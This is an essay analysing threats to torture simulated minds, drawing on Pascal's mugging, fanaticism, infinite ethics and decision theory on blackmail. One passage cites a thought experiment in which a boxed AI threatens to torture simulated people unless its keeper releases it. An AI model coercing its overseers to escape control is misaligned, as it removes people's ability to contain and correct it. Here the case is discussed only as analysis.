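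In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Bruno (2008) called the argument from an infinite universe wishful thinking. He held that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are still rarer than others. The charge has some force, since a view with terrible consequences can still be true. Bostrom's defence is that physics alone doesn't settle how many experiences there are, so a claim about their number gets part of its meaning from its implications for ethics and evidence. But a critic who doesn't share his moral judgement about copied pain could give the claim a different meaning. The argument about evidence seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on that judgement.

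Leaving the dispute unresolved has little effect on the target's answer. If she considers the two views equally likely and ignores the five originals as negligible, the threshold for t × (p − q) rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. When t × (p − q) is 1, she would have to be about 99 per cent sure of Unification for refusal to be better. Unification also covers only copies in exactly the same state, so a threatener could play a different sequence of noises to each copy and produce a trillion different experiences with almost no extra effort.

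### How many minds are in a sphere?

Even under Duplication, the number of captives depends on how the spheres are built. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer's wires and other parts lengthwise to make two computers running the same program. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving apart two halves that are insulated from each other. So if the program is a conscious mind, the second mind must appear when insulation is placed between the halves. From then on, a fault or a new input in one half would not affect the other. By this test, a machine that doubles every logic gate but merges the outputs after each step runs only one mind.

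Insulation and reliability also come in degrees. Bostrom considers a computer whose parts give the right output with some probability, but which happens to complete a run without error. He thinks it implausible that the experience it produces would vanish at some exact level of reliability, and suggests that the quantity of experience declines gradually as reliability falls. A machine might then produce 0.85 of a mind. The pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

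A target with the aliens' engineering diagrams could therefore question their figure of a trillion. But the aliens claim to hold a hundred captives for each citizen, so the captives would still outnumber the citizens unless the figure was at least a hundred times too high.

### Pascal's mugging

When the threatener names a larger N, the value of p − q needed to justify surrender falls in proportion. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme case, in which a stranger demands five dollars. He says that our world is a simulation and that, unless he is paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

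The stranger's story is extremely improbable, but comparing the outcomes favours refusal only if it is improbable enough to offset the stakes. One standard way of assigning probabilities before seeing evidence halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so twenty extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million. However, a short computer program can specify 3^^^^3, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was sure that paying would be a mistake but couldn't say which step in the reasoning was wrong. He worried about an artificial intelligence that would follow the calculation without noticing a problem.

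A similar problem arises with much smaller numbers. If a life is worth ten million dollars, five dollars is worth one two-millionth of a life. The target of a threat to kill a trillion captives should then pay five dollars if doing so lowers the probability of the killing by more than one in two quintillion. Hardly anyone can claim to judge probabilities that finely.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values the contents of the wallet at one happy day. He therefore expects to gain 100 days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet. Bostrom keeps every quantity finite so that nobody can blame the result on the mathematics of infinity. *Pascal's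 Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post from 2010, points out that someone committed to ignoring all blackmail can dismiss Yudkowsky's mugger but still has to answer Bostrom's.

### Smaller probabilities for larger claims

In the dialogue, Pascal thinks there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, and a much smaller chance that he will bring 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notices that the mugger doesn't object to the lower estimate, and bases his reply on it. If Pascal's confidence falls faster than the promised sum grows, no promise is large enough to justify handing over his wallet.

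Hiller and Hasan test the idea in a dialogue of their own. Their Pascal sets the probability of receiving x days of bliss at 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected reward from any single promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says that, for any promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. The expected reward now grows without limit as x increases, even after Pascal heavily discounts it for the chance that the mugger invented the colleagues. Pascal can adopt a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but his only reason for choosing it would be to keep his wallet.

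The economist Robin Hanson suggested an independent reason for a steep fall. Very few people can each have sole control over the fate of the same N others, so before looking at any evidence, the target should give herself roughly one chance in N of having that much influence. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The penalty grows in proportion to N, so N × (p − q) stays about the same whatever number the threatener names, and only the strength of his evidence matters. For the aliens' trillion captives, the penalty is a factor of a trillion, and about 40 bits of evidence would cancel it. Working spheres and verified diagrams might supply that much.

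Yudkowsky illustrates the drawbacks of the leverage penalty with a mugger who claims he can save a googolplex of lives (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The mugger tears a burning hole in the sky, and his target still refuses, because no human being could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. She then rejects a colleague's well-confirmed equations for dark energy, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people. The penalty also seems to let a bystander who overhears the mugger find his story far more credible than the target does on the same evidence, because the bystander has no such influence over those lives. Yudkowsky still saw no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a penalty for complexity.

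*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the blunter policy of being extremely confident that such muggers are lying or mistaken. It concedes that an agent who gives huge claims a low prior probability may still take some long-shot gambles.

### A ceiling on badness

Utility is bounded if there are fixed limits to how good or bad any outcome can be. If harm to any number of captives counts for at most B deaths, surrender can't be worthwhile unless p − q exceeds K / B. Once the threatened harm is close to that limit, raising the number of captives, even to 3^^^^3, adds almost nothing to the case for surrender.

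A ceiling on how bad an outcome can be helps much less against modest muggers. With a ceiling of a quadrillion deaths, the target would still pay five dollars to lower the probability of the worst outcome by one in a sextillion (10^21). She would need a ceiling of about 500 deaths to refuse when the difference is one in a billion, and she would then regard a massacre of 500 people as no better than the end of the world.

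A ceiling also distorts choices between large harms. Suppose a threatener holds 21 trillion captives and lets the target decide whether he will torture ten trillion of them, picked at random, or toss a coin and torture all or none. If torturing ten trillion is already nine-tenths as bad as her ceiling allows, she prefers the coin toss, because its expected badness is at most half the ceiling. Yet the coin toss is worse for every captive, since it raises each one's chance of torture from about 48 per cent to 50 per cent.

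### Ignoring very small probabilities

The target might instead treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that her choice will then depend on how she divides up the possibilities. He imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who are testing identical missiles and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 people inside, so he must not fire. Doris's missile is just as likely to go astray, but it has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

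The same thing can happen to the target of a threat. She may take "the captives suffer" seriously as a single possibility, then ignore it after dividing it into separate possibilities by the exact number of captives. Barrington adds that differences between outcomes stop counting when their probability is below the threshold. The target would then be indifferent between a threat to ten captives and an equally improbable threat to ten trillion. She would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that would win her a fortune if the captives turned out to be real.

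### Opposite threats

Hiller and Hasan's own solution keeps the ordinary expected-value rule and adapts an old objection to Pascal's Wager, that a god who rewards unbelief is as possible as one who rewards faith. They argue that for every fantastic result of handing over the wallet, there is an equally likely fantastic result of keeping it. For example, another stranger might reward Pascal because he refused. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to only one of these possibilities. By the same reasoning, someone is as likely to torture simulated people because the target gave in as because the target refused, so p and q are equal.

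This doesn't commit them to ignoring small probabilities in general. A car journey has only a tiny chance of making climate change noticeably worse, but it is more likely to do harm than good, so no equal chance of benefit cancels the risk.

Yudkowsky had already objected that the cancellation must be exact, because with 3^^^^3 lives at stake the slightest imbalance decides the matter. One reader of his post thought that paying was as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that, from Pascal's position, nothing favours either side. That fairly describes his ignorance, but not knowing which outcome is more likely isn't a reason to be certain that they are equally likely. The symmetry also disappears as soon as the threatener produces real evidence, as in Fred's case, where nobody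 has shown him a sphere that will torture people if humanity surrenders.

### Fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes can outweigh anything else. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states it for disasters as well as benefits: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Fanaticism is hard to reject, even though it seems absurd when a mugger exploits it.

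Suppose one captive is certain to be tortured. Most people would think it worse if the torture were 10 per cent less likely but there were a hundred times as many captives. After 400 such changes, the probability is about one in two quintillion and the number of captives is 10^800. If every change makes things worse, and if "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, this remote possibility is worse than the certain torture of one captive.

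Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome properties. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In the example, a timid target would have to hold at some step that a slightly lower probability of torture outweighs any increase in the number of captives.

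For anyone who cares about distant beings, timidity also creates a problem that Beckstead and Thomas call "strange dependence on space and time". If badness has a ceiling, an extra trillion victims matter less when there is already a lot of suffering elsewhere. The target would have to estimate the suffering in galaxies unrelated to the threat before she could decide whether to give in.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. The advice suits a target who has to judge probabilities of one in a quintillion, but her estimates could be too low as well as too high.

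Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces the rule of maximising expected value with a weaker one, which forbids an option only if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Without further assumptions the rule forbids very little. Paying to prevent an unlikely disaster, for example, leaves the target slightly worse off in most cases and far better off in a few, so neither paying nor refusing dominates. But the target is also unsure how much good and bad there is in the rest of the world. Tarsney proves that enough of this background uncertainty makes many options with higher expected value dominant, though not those whose advantage rests on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. The rule can therefore require the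 target to yield to a credible threat, while permitting but not requiring her to refuse a mugger whose threat is extreme but very improbable. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is unavoidable for anyone who judges her options partly by the total value in the world, as a target who cares about distant captives does.

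## What changes if the simulations can be stopped, or can run indefinitely?

In *The Aliens have Landed!*, a general can stop the torture by crushing a sphere in his hand, and the torture otherwise has no end date. A target who can stop the torture herself may have a better option than surrender, so comparing surrender only with refusal could leave out her best choice. If the torture would never end, she may lose far more by refusing than she would if the harm were a fixed amount.

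### When the target can stop every simulation

Suppose the aliens had promised not to replace any spheres, and all 2,376 were on the map. The target could end the torture either by surrendering, which would cause ten billion deaths, or by collecting the spheres, which would take a few thousand journeys. She would then have no reason to surrender, whatever she believes about simulated minds or very large numbers.

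The attack can be worth trying even if it might fail. Let s be the probability that it ends the torture, A the number of deaths it causes, and K again the number of deaths caused by surrender. A target who attacks first, and surrenders only if the attack fails, expects A + (1 − s) × K deaths, which is fewer than K whenever s × K is greater than A. With K at ten billion, an attack that causes a million deaths is worth trying before surrender if it has more than one chance in 10,000 of success. This assumes that a failed attack doesn't make the threat worse.

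Readers of the story suggested several ways to fight. One wanted to hack the spheres. Another wanted war, because defeating the aliens would also spare whoever they meant to threaten next. A third suggested that humanity build supercomputers and threaten to torture trillions of simulated aliens in return. That seems a poor plan, since nobody knows whether the aliens care about simulated aliens, and carrying out the threat would create a second population of captives. Hacking might at least get the original captives out alive.

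An attack must also stop the simulations before the torture is finished. In another thought experiment discussed on LessWrong, an artificial intelligence confined to a computer threatens to torture simulated people unless its keeper releases it. Several readers said they would cut the power at once. Others replied that a fast enough machine could finish the torture before the keeper reached the plug. One reader proposed saving the machine's memory before cutting the power, so that people with better computers could later recover the victims and give them enough good life to make up for their suffering.

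### When the threatener replaces what the target destroys

The aliens promise two new spheres for each one that humans destroy, so destroying one of the 2,376 would leave 2,377. Destroying them all would leave 4,752, all out of reach. If each new sphere held as many captives as an old one, there would be two trillion captives. Humanity would also have lost the only spheres it could study.

The aliens may be bluffing when they threaten to replace each destroyed sphere with two new ones. If they follow through with probability v, each destroyed sphere leads on average to 2 × v new ones, so an attack reduces the expected number of spheres if v is below one half. There is some reason to doubt that they would follow through. More captives would put more pressure on humanity even without an attack, so if new spheres were easy to build, the aliens would presumably have built them already. If new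 spheres are hard to build, the aliens may not want to build them after an attack either, unless they care about being known to keep their word.

The number of spheres may also be a poor measure of the torture. Fred says the spheres convert sunlight to heat. Sunlight is about 900 times weaker at Neptune's distance than at Earth's, so two spheres there would collect about 1/450 of the light that one collects here. If light limits how fast they compute, replacing a crushed sphere on Earth with two at that distance would cut the torture by more than 99 per cent. The author probably didn't intend this, and the aliens could fit larger collectors or use another fuel. But a target should ask how much torture the replacements can run, as well as how many there will be.

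She might also look for a rescue that destroys nothing. Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg, who writes on the ethics of brain emulation, has proposed giving virtual painkillers to simulated laboratory mice. If hackers could do the same for the captives, the spheres would stay intact and the aliens' promise, as worded, would not apply. The aliens could extend it to cover this kind of rescue. If they did, and were likely to keep it, humanity would have to surrender or refuse.

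### When only the threatener can stop them

Suppose someone makes a one-off threat to torture a trillion captives for ten days unless the target surrenders by noon. After noon, surrender can't help the captives unless the threatener changes his terms, and torturing them can't get him anything from the target. If he makes an open-ended threat instead, he can keep offering to stop the torture, and the target can accept on any day.

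The expected harm of refusing an open-ended threat depends on how long the threatener keeps going. With N captives as before, let r be the harm that a day of torture does to each of them, measured in deaths, and h the probability that he gives up at the end of any given day. The first day does N × r of harm. The second day of torture happens with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. If the target never surrenders, the expected total is

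N × r × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …] = N × r / h

The factor 1/h is the expected number of days of torture. If N is 10^12, r is 0.001 and h is 0.1, the torture does as much harm each day as a billion deaths and lasts ten days on average. The expected harm is then 10^10 deaths, which equals K, the death of everyone on Earth. If h is 0.2, the expected harm falls to five billion deaths and refusal is better. If h is 0.05, it rises to 20 billion and surrender is better. If h is 0.01, it is 100 billion.

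All this assumes that surrender ends the torture at once. If it does so only with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing, surrender is better when c × N × r / h is greater than K. If c is 0.8, h would have to be below 0.08 for surrender to be better.

Fred's aliens don't even offer to stop at once. They will continue until humanity has marched all its citizens into camps that it has yet to build. If this takes T days, and the aliens have no reason to give up while humans are obeying them, surrender is better only when

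N × r × (1/h − T) > K

With the figures above, the target should then surrender only if 1/h is greater than T + 10. If the camps took a year to build and fill, she would have to expect the aliens to continue the torture for more than 375 days after a refusal. If h were 0.1, surrender would kill ten billion people and lengthen the torture from an expected ten days to a year.

An open-ended threat gives the target time to look for a way to intervene. If she has a 0.05 chance each day of rescuing the captives, independent of the threatener's 0.1 chance of giving up, the torture has a 0.145 chance of ending each day. Its expected harm is about 6.9 billion deaths, which is less than the harm from surrendering immediately.

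### The same choice every day

Torture that has already happened doesn't affect the comparison between surrendering and refusing, because it counts equally on both sides. After a hundred days of refusal, the captives have suffered a hundred days of torture whatever the target does next. Her feelings about that suffering are no evidence of how much torture surrender would prevent from now on, whether she feels she must hold out so that they didn't suffer for nothing or give in because they have suffered so much.

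If h stays the same, the target faces the same choice every day, so a good reason to refuse on the first day is just as good on the thousandth. Refusing for one more day brings a loss of N × r, which is a billion deaths, and a chance h of avoiding the loss K from surrendering, which is worth h × K. When h is 0.1, the two amounts are equal.

In practice she will probably learn something about h. Suppose that 999 threateners in 1,000 give up with a daily probability of 0.2, and the other one with a daily probability of 0.001. At first she expects to win quickly, and waiting is clearly better. But each day without a concession makes it more likely that she is facing the stubborn one. After 32 days the probability of that is slightly above one half, her estimate of h has fallen below 0.1, and she should surrender. Past torture therefore does affect her decision, but only as evidence of what the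 threatener will do next.

An impatient threatener who knew this would have a reason to hold out for 32 days. Game theorists call this kind of contest a war of attrition: two rivals each lose something every day they stay in, and whoever stays longer wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in the 1970s to explain contests in which animals display at each other instead of fighting. In a standard solution, each side quits at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and quitting. Here the threatener would give up with probability N × r / K, or 0.1, each day. The target would surrender with probability k / G each day, where k is what the threatener loses per day by running the spheres and G is what her surrender is worth to him. If k is a millionth of G, a one-in-a-million chance that she will surrender today is enough to keep him going.

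The model doesn't allow for the fact that a threatener, unlike a stag, can secretly switch the simulation off, save the electricity and go on sending old videos. If there is a 10 per cent chance each day that he does this, and the target can't tell, the chance that anyone is still in pain after 30 days is only 4 per cent. She should then become less inclined to surrender as time passes, whereas a target who could see that the simulation was still running would become more inclined to.

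### Why carry on after a firm refusal?

Once the threatener knows that the target will never surrender, he should stop the simulations if they use even a small amount of his resources. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, considers whether the makers of a simulated world would shut it down, and notes that programmers routinely terminate a program that uses too much of a computer's resources, because this is simpler and safer than modifying it. A threatener who wanted his spheres for something else would have a similar reason to shut the simulations down. Otherwise he may leave them running, since a machine powered by sunlight continues without any further decision from him.

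He may also keep the simulations running to impress other targets. This reason is weaker if they see only his videos, because he can then stop the simulations without losing his reputation.

If the threatener has built a machine that continues the torture until it receives a signal of surrender, h is almost zero and c is close to one, the combination that most favours surrender. Threateners therefore have a motive to build such machines if they expect targets to reason this way.

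A threatener who enjoys the torture will persist too, but he has little reason to stop when the target obeys, so both h and c are close to zero for him. The target can therefore infer very little from a low h until she knows the reason for it. If a threatener has not stopped for a year, she would need to know whether he is bound by a machine that a signal would turn off or whether he enjoys the torture.

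### How long is "indefinitely"?

A threat to torture people indefinitely usually means only that nobody has set an end date. The spheres run on sunlight, and the Sun will shine for about another five billion years, or 1.8 trillion days. If nothing stopped the torture before then, it would do as much harm as 1.8 × 10^21 deaths, which is about 180 billion times K but still finite.

Other sources of energy run out too. A threatener can't avoid this by simulating a world with unlimited energy and running the torture there, because, as Greene points out, computation inside a simulation depends on computation outside it. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilisation in an ever-expanding universe could think for ever on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating in between. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman later argued that this fails if the expansion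 accelerates, as astronomers now believe it does. Even if a machine did run for ever, finite memory would give it a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually repeat itself if it followed fixed rules and received no outside input. Anyone who thinks that identical experiences count only once would then say that the harm had stopped growing.

Simulations can run faster than real time. Greene cites a conservative estimate that a computer using mechanisms we already understand could simulate all of human history a million times every second. With a small part of that power, a threatener could put his captives through centuries of torture before the target finished reading his demand. In the duration formula, r is the harm done per day of the target's time, so running the simulations 1,000 times faster raises r from 0.001 to 1. One day of torture, measured in the target's time, is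 then a hundred times as bad as surrender. But if energy limits the total amount of torture, running the simulations faster uses it up sooner, so most of the extra harm would otherwise have come later.

### If the torture would never end

Suppose nonetheless that the torture could go on for ever. If h is zero, N × r / h has no finite value. This is an overwhelming case for surrender only if surrender is certain to prevent endless torture. Suppose instead that refusing brings a 90 per cent chance of endless torture and surrendering a 10 per cent chance. Any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so the two options have equal expected losses and K makes no difference. The number of captives makes no difference either, because torturing one person for ever already makes the total infinite.

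Philosophers who work on infinite ethics, the comparison of outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad, have looked for better methods. The target might add up the expected harm from each option through the end of each day, then choose the option whose total eventually becomes lower and stays lower. In the example, refusing raises the chance of torture by 0.8, so by day T it has added 0.8 × N × r × T of expected harm. This passes K after 12.5 days and keeps growing, so surrender is better. That answer seems sensible for those odds. But if surrender lowered the chance of endless torture by only one in a billion, refusal would still become the worse option after about 27 million years, and a target using this method would still kill everyone on Earth.

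If the rest of the universe already contains infinite suffering, a further trillion captives don't increase the total, and neither does anything else the target might do. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. The target can avoid it here by adding up only the harm that depends on her choice, but then she is no longer judging whole outcomes by their totals.

Giving less weight to later harm, or discounting it, would make the sum finite, as would a limit on how bad an outcome can be. But at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the endless torture is still as bad as about 36 trillion deaths, which is thousands of times as bad as surrender. The target would have to discount by 10 per cent a day to make refusal and surrender equally bad. A day of torture one year from now would then matter about 50 quadrillion times less than a day of torture today, which is hard to defend to someone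 who will live through it.

She can more reasonably allow for the chance that something else ends the torture, such as a hardware fault, a meteorite or a change of government among the aliens. This affects h without assuming that later pain matters less. With h at one in a billion per day, the expected harm is 10^18 deaths. A target who accepts that figure will surrender if surrender is likely to work, and she doesn't need a theory of infinity to decide this.

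### When nobody can stop the torture

If the threatener cannot stop the torture, an agent who surrenders loses K without helping the captives, however many there are and however much they suffer. The threatener may have built a machine that does not respond to any signal, including his own. He may die or lose control of his spheres. He may also be too far away to learn of the surrender in time. If he is a hundred light years from Earth and the torture lasts fifty years, the news will reach him at least fifty years after the torture has ended.

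The target may not know she is in this position. If she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the threatener can still stop the torture, and thinks he would stop it if he could, then c is 0.05. With N and r as before, surrender is better only if h is below 0.005.

A threatener who admits that he can no longer help these captives may threaten to torture others. That is a new threat, and the target should weigh it by what giving in would do for the new captives. The suffering of the earlier captives may make her believe him, but she can't relieve it by giving in now.

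### Rescue or killing?

When Thud crushed the sphere, the people simulated in it stopped suffering, but they also stopped existing, at least in that sphere. If that amounts to killing them, there is a moral reason against attacking the spheres that is missing from the comparison so far.

According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg once switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He reflected that the network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the question of whether destroying an AI system with moral status is comparable to killing an animal. Destroying a copy of a human brain seems closer to killing a person. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg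 as saying that if we may not pull the plug on a human being, we may not pull it on that person's emulation either.

One participant in a LessWrong argument denied that switching off a simulation harms anyone. He argued that if he turned off a computer that was printing the digits of pi, the later digits would still exist, and he would only lose the chance to see them. In the same way, he said, simulated people exist in their own space and time, and the computer merely lets us watch them.

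Other participants found little comfort in this. One said that if he lost his journal, it would not help him to hear that the same text was in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. He also imagined hiking in the woods, finding an injured man and leaving him to die. If the universe is large enough, an identical hiker on another Earth may rescue an identical man, but that does not help the man who was left to die. When the defender claimed that one can unplug a simulation but not a reality, another reader answered that a gun can unplug a human being. The defender replied that after a shooting time continues and the body decays, whereas nothing happens next in an unplugged simulation.

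*Algorithmic idealism* (2024), a physics paper, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It proposes that a person at any moment is an abstract pattern, and that what she will probably experience next depends only on that pattern, through a universal rule for extending past regularities. Suppose that Charlie lives in a computer simulation and nothing outside interferes with it. If the owner switches the computer off, the rule still predicts that Charlie will go on experiencing her world. The paper compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. It also treats the theory as unlikely to be true.

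Both arguments do the target more harm than good. If switching off a closed simulation takes nothing from the people in it, it can't release them from torture either, and by the same logic starting one doesn't create their suffering. Attacking the spheres and surrendering to have them stopped would then both be pointless. Outside interference complicates the theory but doesn't make torture harmless. If the owner suddenly placed a giant pink rabbit beside Charlie's house, Charlie would probably go on in a world without the rabbit, while a different subject with her memories took over the figure on the screen. That new subject would be as conscious as Charlie, and so would one who found herself being tortured. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) warns against inferring from the theory that ending a simulation is morally harmless, since that conclusion needs further premises about welfare and identity.

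*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the worry for a different reason. Like Seth, it ties experience to being alive, and it concludes that a machine's plea for its life is just output and that anyone may switch the machine off. If that is right, the spheres contain no one who could be killed or tortured, so the threat endangers no one.

A target who takes the captives seriously then has to consider what they would lose if they were switched off. *Value of a Computational Process?* (2012) describes a person who survives an accident as an emulation, lives happily, and then cuts off all contact with the outside world. Someone suggests turning the emulation off. Other people might not notice, but the person would lose a life worth having. The captives are just as isolated, but their lives contain only torture.

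*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imaginary AI whose developers routinely delete copies of her. By common-sense standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is an excuse, such as having no other means of self-defence. The captives threaten nobody, so self-defence hardly excuses deleting them. The paper also considers the deprivation account, on which death is bad because of the good things it takes away. If Emma were otherwise well treated, death could be worse for her than for a typical human, because she might have lived indefinitely. On the same account, deletion would benefit a captive who would otherwise be tortured until the Sun burns out.

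This changes if the target can get the captive out. Deleting a captive whom she could move to decent surroundings would deprive the captive of a long and possibly happy life. So a rescuer who can save the files should not simply crush the spheres. If she doesn't yet know what she can do for the captives, she should pause them, which stops the pain immediately and leaves every other option open. Some bioethicists have similarly discussed freezing patients in unbearable pain, in the hope that doctors could one day revive and cure them.

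The LessWrong readers mostly had no objection to pausing a simulation. One held that a simulated person dies only when the information needed to restart them is lost, so halting, saving and restarting does no harm. On this view, if someone leaves the disk to decay in a landfill, the harm occurs when nobody can recover the data. Another thought that halting a simulation creates a potential harm at that moment, and that it matters whether the person who halts it intends to restart it.

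The same reader thought that restoring an earlier state does harm if it makes the later state unrecoverable, though perhaps less harm than death, depending on how much is lost. If rescuers restored a captive to the state of her original brain scan, she would lose only her memories of the torture. Many people would choose that for themselves. But the torture would still have happened, just as a patient given a drug that erases his memory of an operation may still have felt pain during it.

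### What happens to the captives after surrender?

The threatener might keep his promise by deleting the captives. Their loss would be smaller than it looks if somebody then restarted the original scans, because those people could go on living from the moment they were scanned. Deletion would remove only the versions of them that had been tortured. But after the surrender that Fred proposes, nobody would be left on Earth to restart the scans.

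Deletion, even as a mercy, also need not be final if a copy of the file survives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. No such law would bind the aliens, who could delete all trillion captives when humanity surrendered and reload them later to extort another planet. A target would gain little by asking for the files, because the aliens could keep copies.

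The verdicts below compare the outcomes of a single threat. They ignore any effect that the target's answer, or a commitment she made in advance, might have on whether people threaten her.

| Case | Options | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target can stop every simulation in time | Rescue, attack, refuse or surrender | Rescue the captives, or attack if rescue is impossible. Surrender is worse unless the attack would cost more than K. |
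| The target can stop some, but the threatener replaces each with two out of reach | Attack, seek a rescue that triggers no replacements, refuse or surrender | Don't attack if the replacements are likely and can run as much torture each. Without a rescue, the choice is the same as when only the threatener can stop the torture. |
| Only the threatener can stop it, one-off threat | Surrender by the deadline or refuse | Surrender if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than K. Afterwards it is too late. |
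| Only the threatener can stop it, open-ended threat | Surrender today or refuse for another day | With h constant and surrender taking effect at once, surrender if c × N × r / h is greater than K. |
| The torture would never end unless the threatener stopped it | Surrender or refuse | Ordinary expected value gives no answer. Comparing running totals favours surrender if it makes endless torture even slightly less likely. |
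| Nobody can stop it, or it is already over | Surrender or refuse | Refuse. Surrender costs K and does nothing for these captives. |

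## Does a policy of refusing prevent such threats?

All these verdicts start from a threat that someone has already made. One reader of *The Aliens have Landed!* replied that what matters is how humanity's readiness to surrender or refuse affects the chance that the aliens issue the ultimatum. The reader compared arguing about whether to care about simulations to debating whether to cross roads on prime-numbered minutes instead of watching the traffic lights. On this view, humanity should refuse if its readiness to do so would have made the ultimatum sufficiently less likely, and surrender if it would have made no difference. The story doesn't say how the aliens chose their target, so readers can't tell which case applies.

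### How much must refusal deter?

A simple condition makes "sufficiently" exact. Let a be the chance of a threat if threateners know that the target yields, and b the chance if they know that she refuses. Let e be the chance that a threatener carries out his threat after a refusal, H the harm he then does, and K, as before, the cost of yielding. If yielding always spares the captives, a target who always yields expects to lose a × K, and one who always refuses expects to lose b × e × H. Refusing is the better policy when

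b × e × H < a × K

Suppose the torture is as bad as death, so that H is 10^12 and K is 10^10, and the aliens always carry out their threats, so that e is 1. Refusing is then better than yielding only if b is less than a hundredth of a, which means that fewer than 1 per cent of the threateners who would approach a yielding target would also approach a refusing one. If the torture is ten times as bad as death, b must be less than a thousandth of a.

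The condition is easier to meet if threateners often back down. If only one in ten carries out his threat, a little more than a tenfold reduction is enough. The value of e should exclude torture that yielding would not have prevented, so a sadist who would torment the captives either way does not add to the harm caused by refusing.

Yielding may also spare the captives only after a delay. If each day of torture again does as much harm as a billion deaths, and the camps take a year to build and fill, the captives suffer the equivalent of 365 billion deaths even though humanity obeys. The total harm from one such threat when humanity yields is then equivalent to 3.75 × 10^11 deaths instead of 10^10. With e × H still at 10^12, refusing is the better policy if it lowers the chance of a threat by more than 62.5 per cent. A policy of refusal is therefore easier to justify against threateners who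 start torturing before their demands are met.

A policy of refusing is harder to justify when the demands are small. If the threatener asks for a hundredth as much and threatens the same harm, refusal has to be a hundred times as effective at deterring threats. But someone who always pays small sums will probably attract many demands, and paying a hundred of them costs as much as paying one that is a hundred times as large. In her case, a and b should stand for expected numbers of threats rather than chances.

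A threatener who copies files can also raise H, the harm he threatens, whenever he likes. This gains him nothing if his target is certain to refuse, but it weakens her reason to adopt a policy of always refusing. With ten times as many captives, it takes only a tenth as many undeterrable threateners to make refusing the worse policy.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a target who refuses even after the threat has arrived. In their example, a blackmailer holds information that would cost him and his victim a million dollars each if published. He has written a program that sends her a letter and publishes the information unless she wires him 1,000 dollars within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, so he runs it only if he predicts that she will pay.

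A causal decision theorist pays because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. An evidential decision theorist also pays because, once she has the letter, refusing would be evidence that she is about to lose $1 million. The blackmailer foresees that both will pay, so he can safely blackmail them.

A functional decision theorist compares what would happen if her decision procedure answered such letters with "pay" and with "refuse". If it answered "pay", the blackmailer's model of her would give the same answer, so he would run the program and she would lose 1,000 dollars. If it answered "refuse", he would almost certainly leave her alone. She therefore refuses, and having already received the letter doesn't change the comparison. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers. Refusing then costs 900 dollars on average and paying costs 1,000, so she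 refuses even though she knows he has misjudged her. This is the policy condition with a and e at 1 and b at 0.0009. If his error rate rose above one in 1,000, she would pay.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reaches the same answer by considering how we would design an agent that might face blackmail. We would want to give it the best mapping from observations to actions, which includes refusing when the threat arrives. An updateless agent also chooses its actions by finding the best mapping.

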